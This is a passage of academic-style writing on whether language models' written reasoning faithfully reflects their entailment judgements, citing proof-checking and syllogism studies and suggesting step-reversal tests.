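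Written reasoning is not a reliable record of a model's entailment judgements either. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write and check proofs in a simple formal notation. Models often wrote a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it alone. Even the best models did this. The task is more demanding than labelling a pair of sentences, but the results show that a model may write down an inference that it would not accept as an entailment.

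Good final answers don't guarantee good reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.8% and 99.3% on the syllogisms of Poddar and colleagues, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou report 49% and 94% on one of their proof-writing tasks. Part of the gap on the proof-writing task may come from the unfamiliar notation. To learn whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes, researchers would have to change the reasoning, for instance by reversing a step about negation, and see whether the label changes to match.
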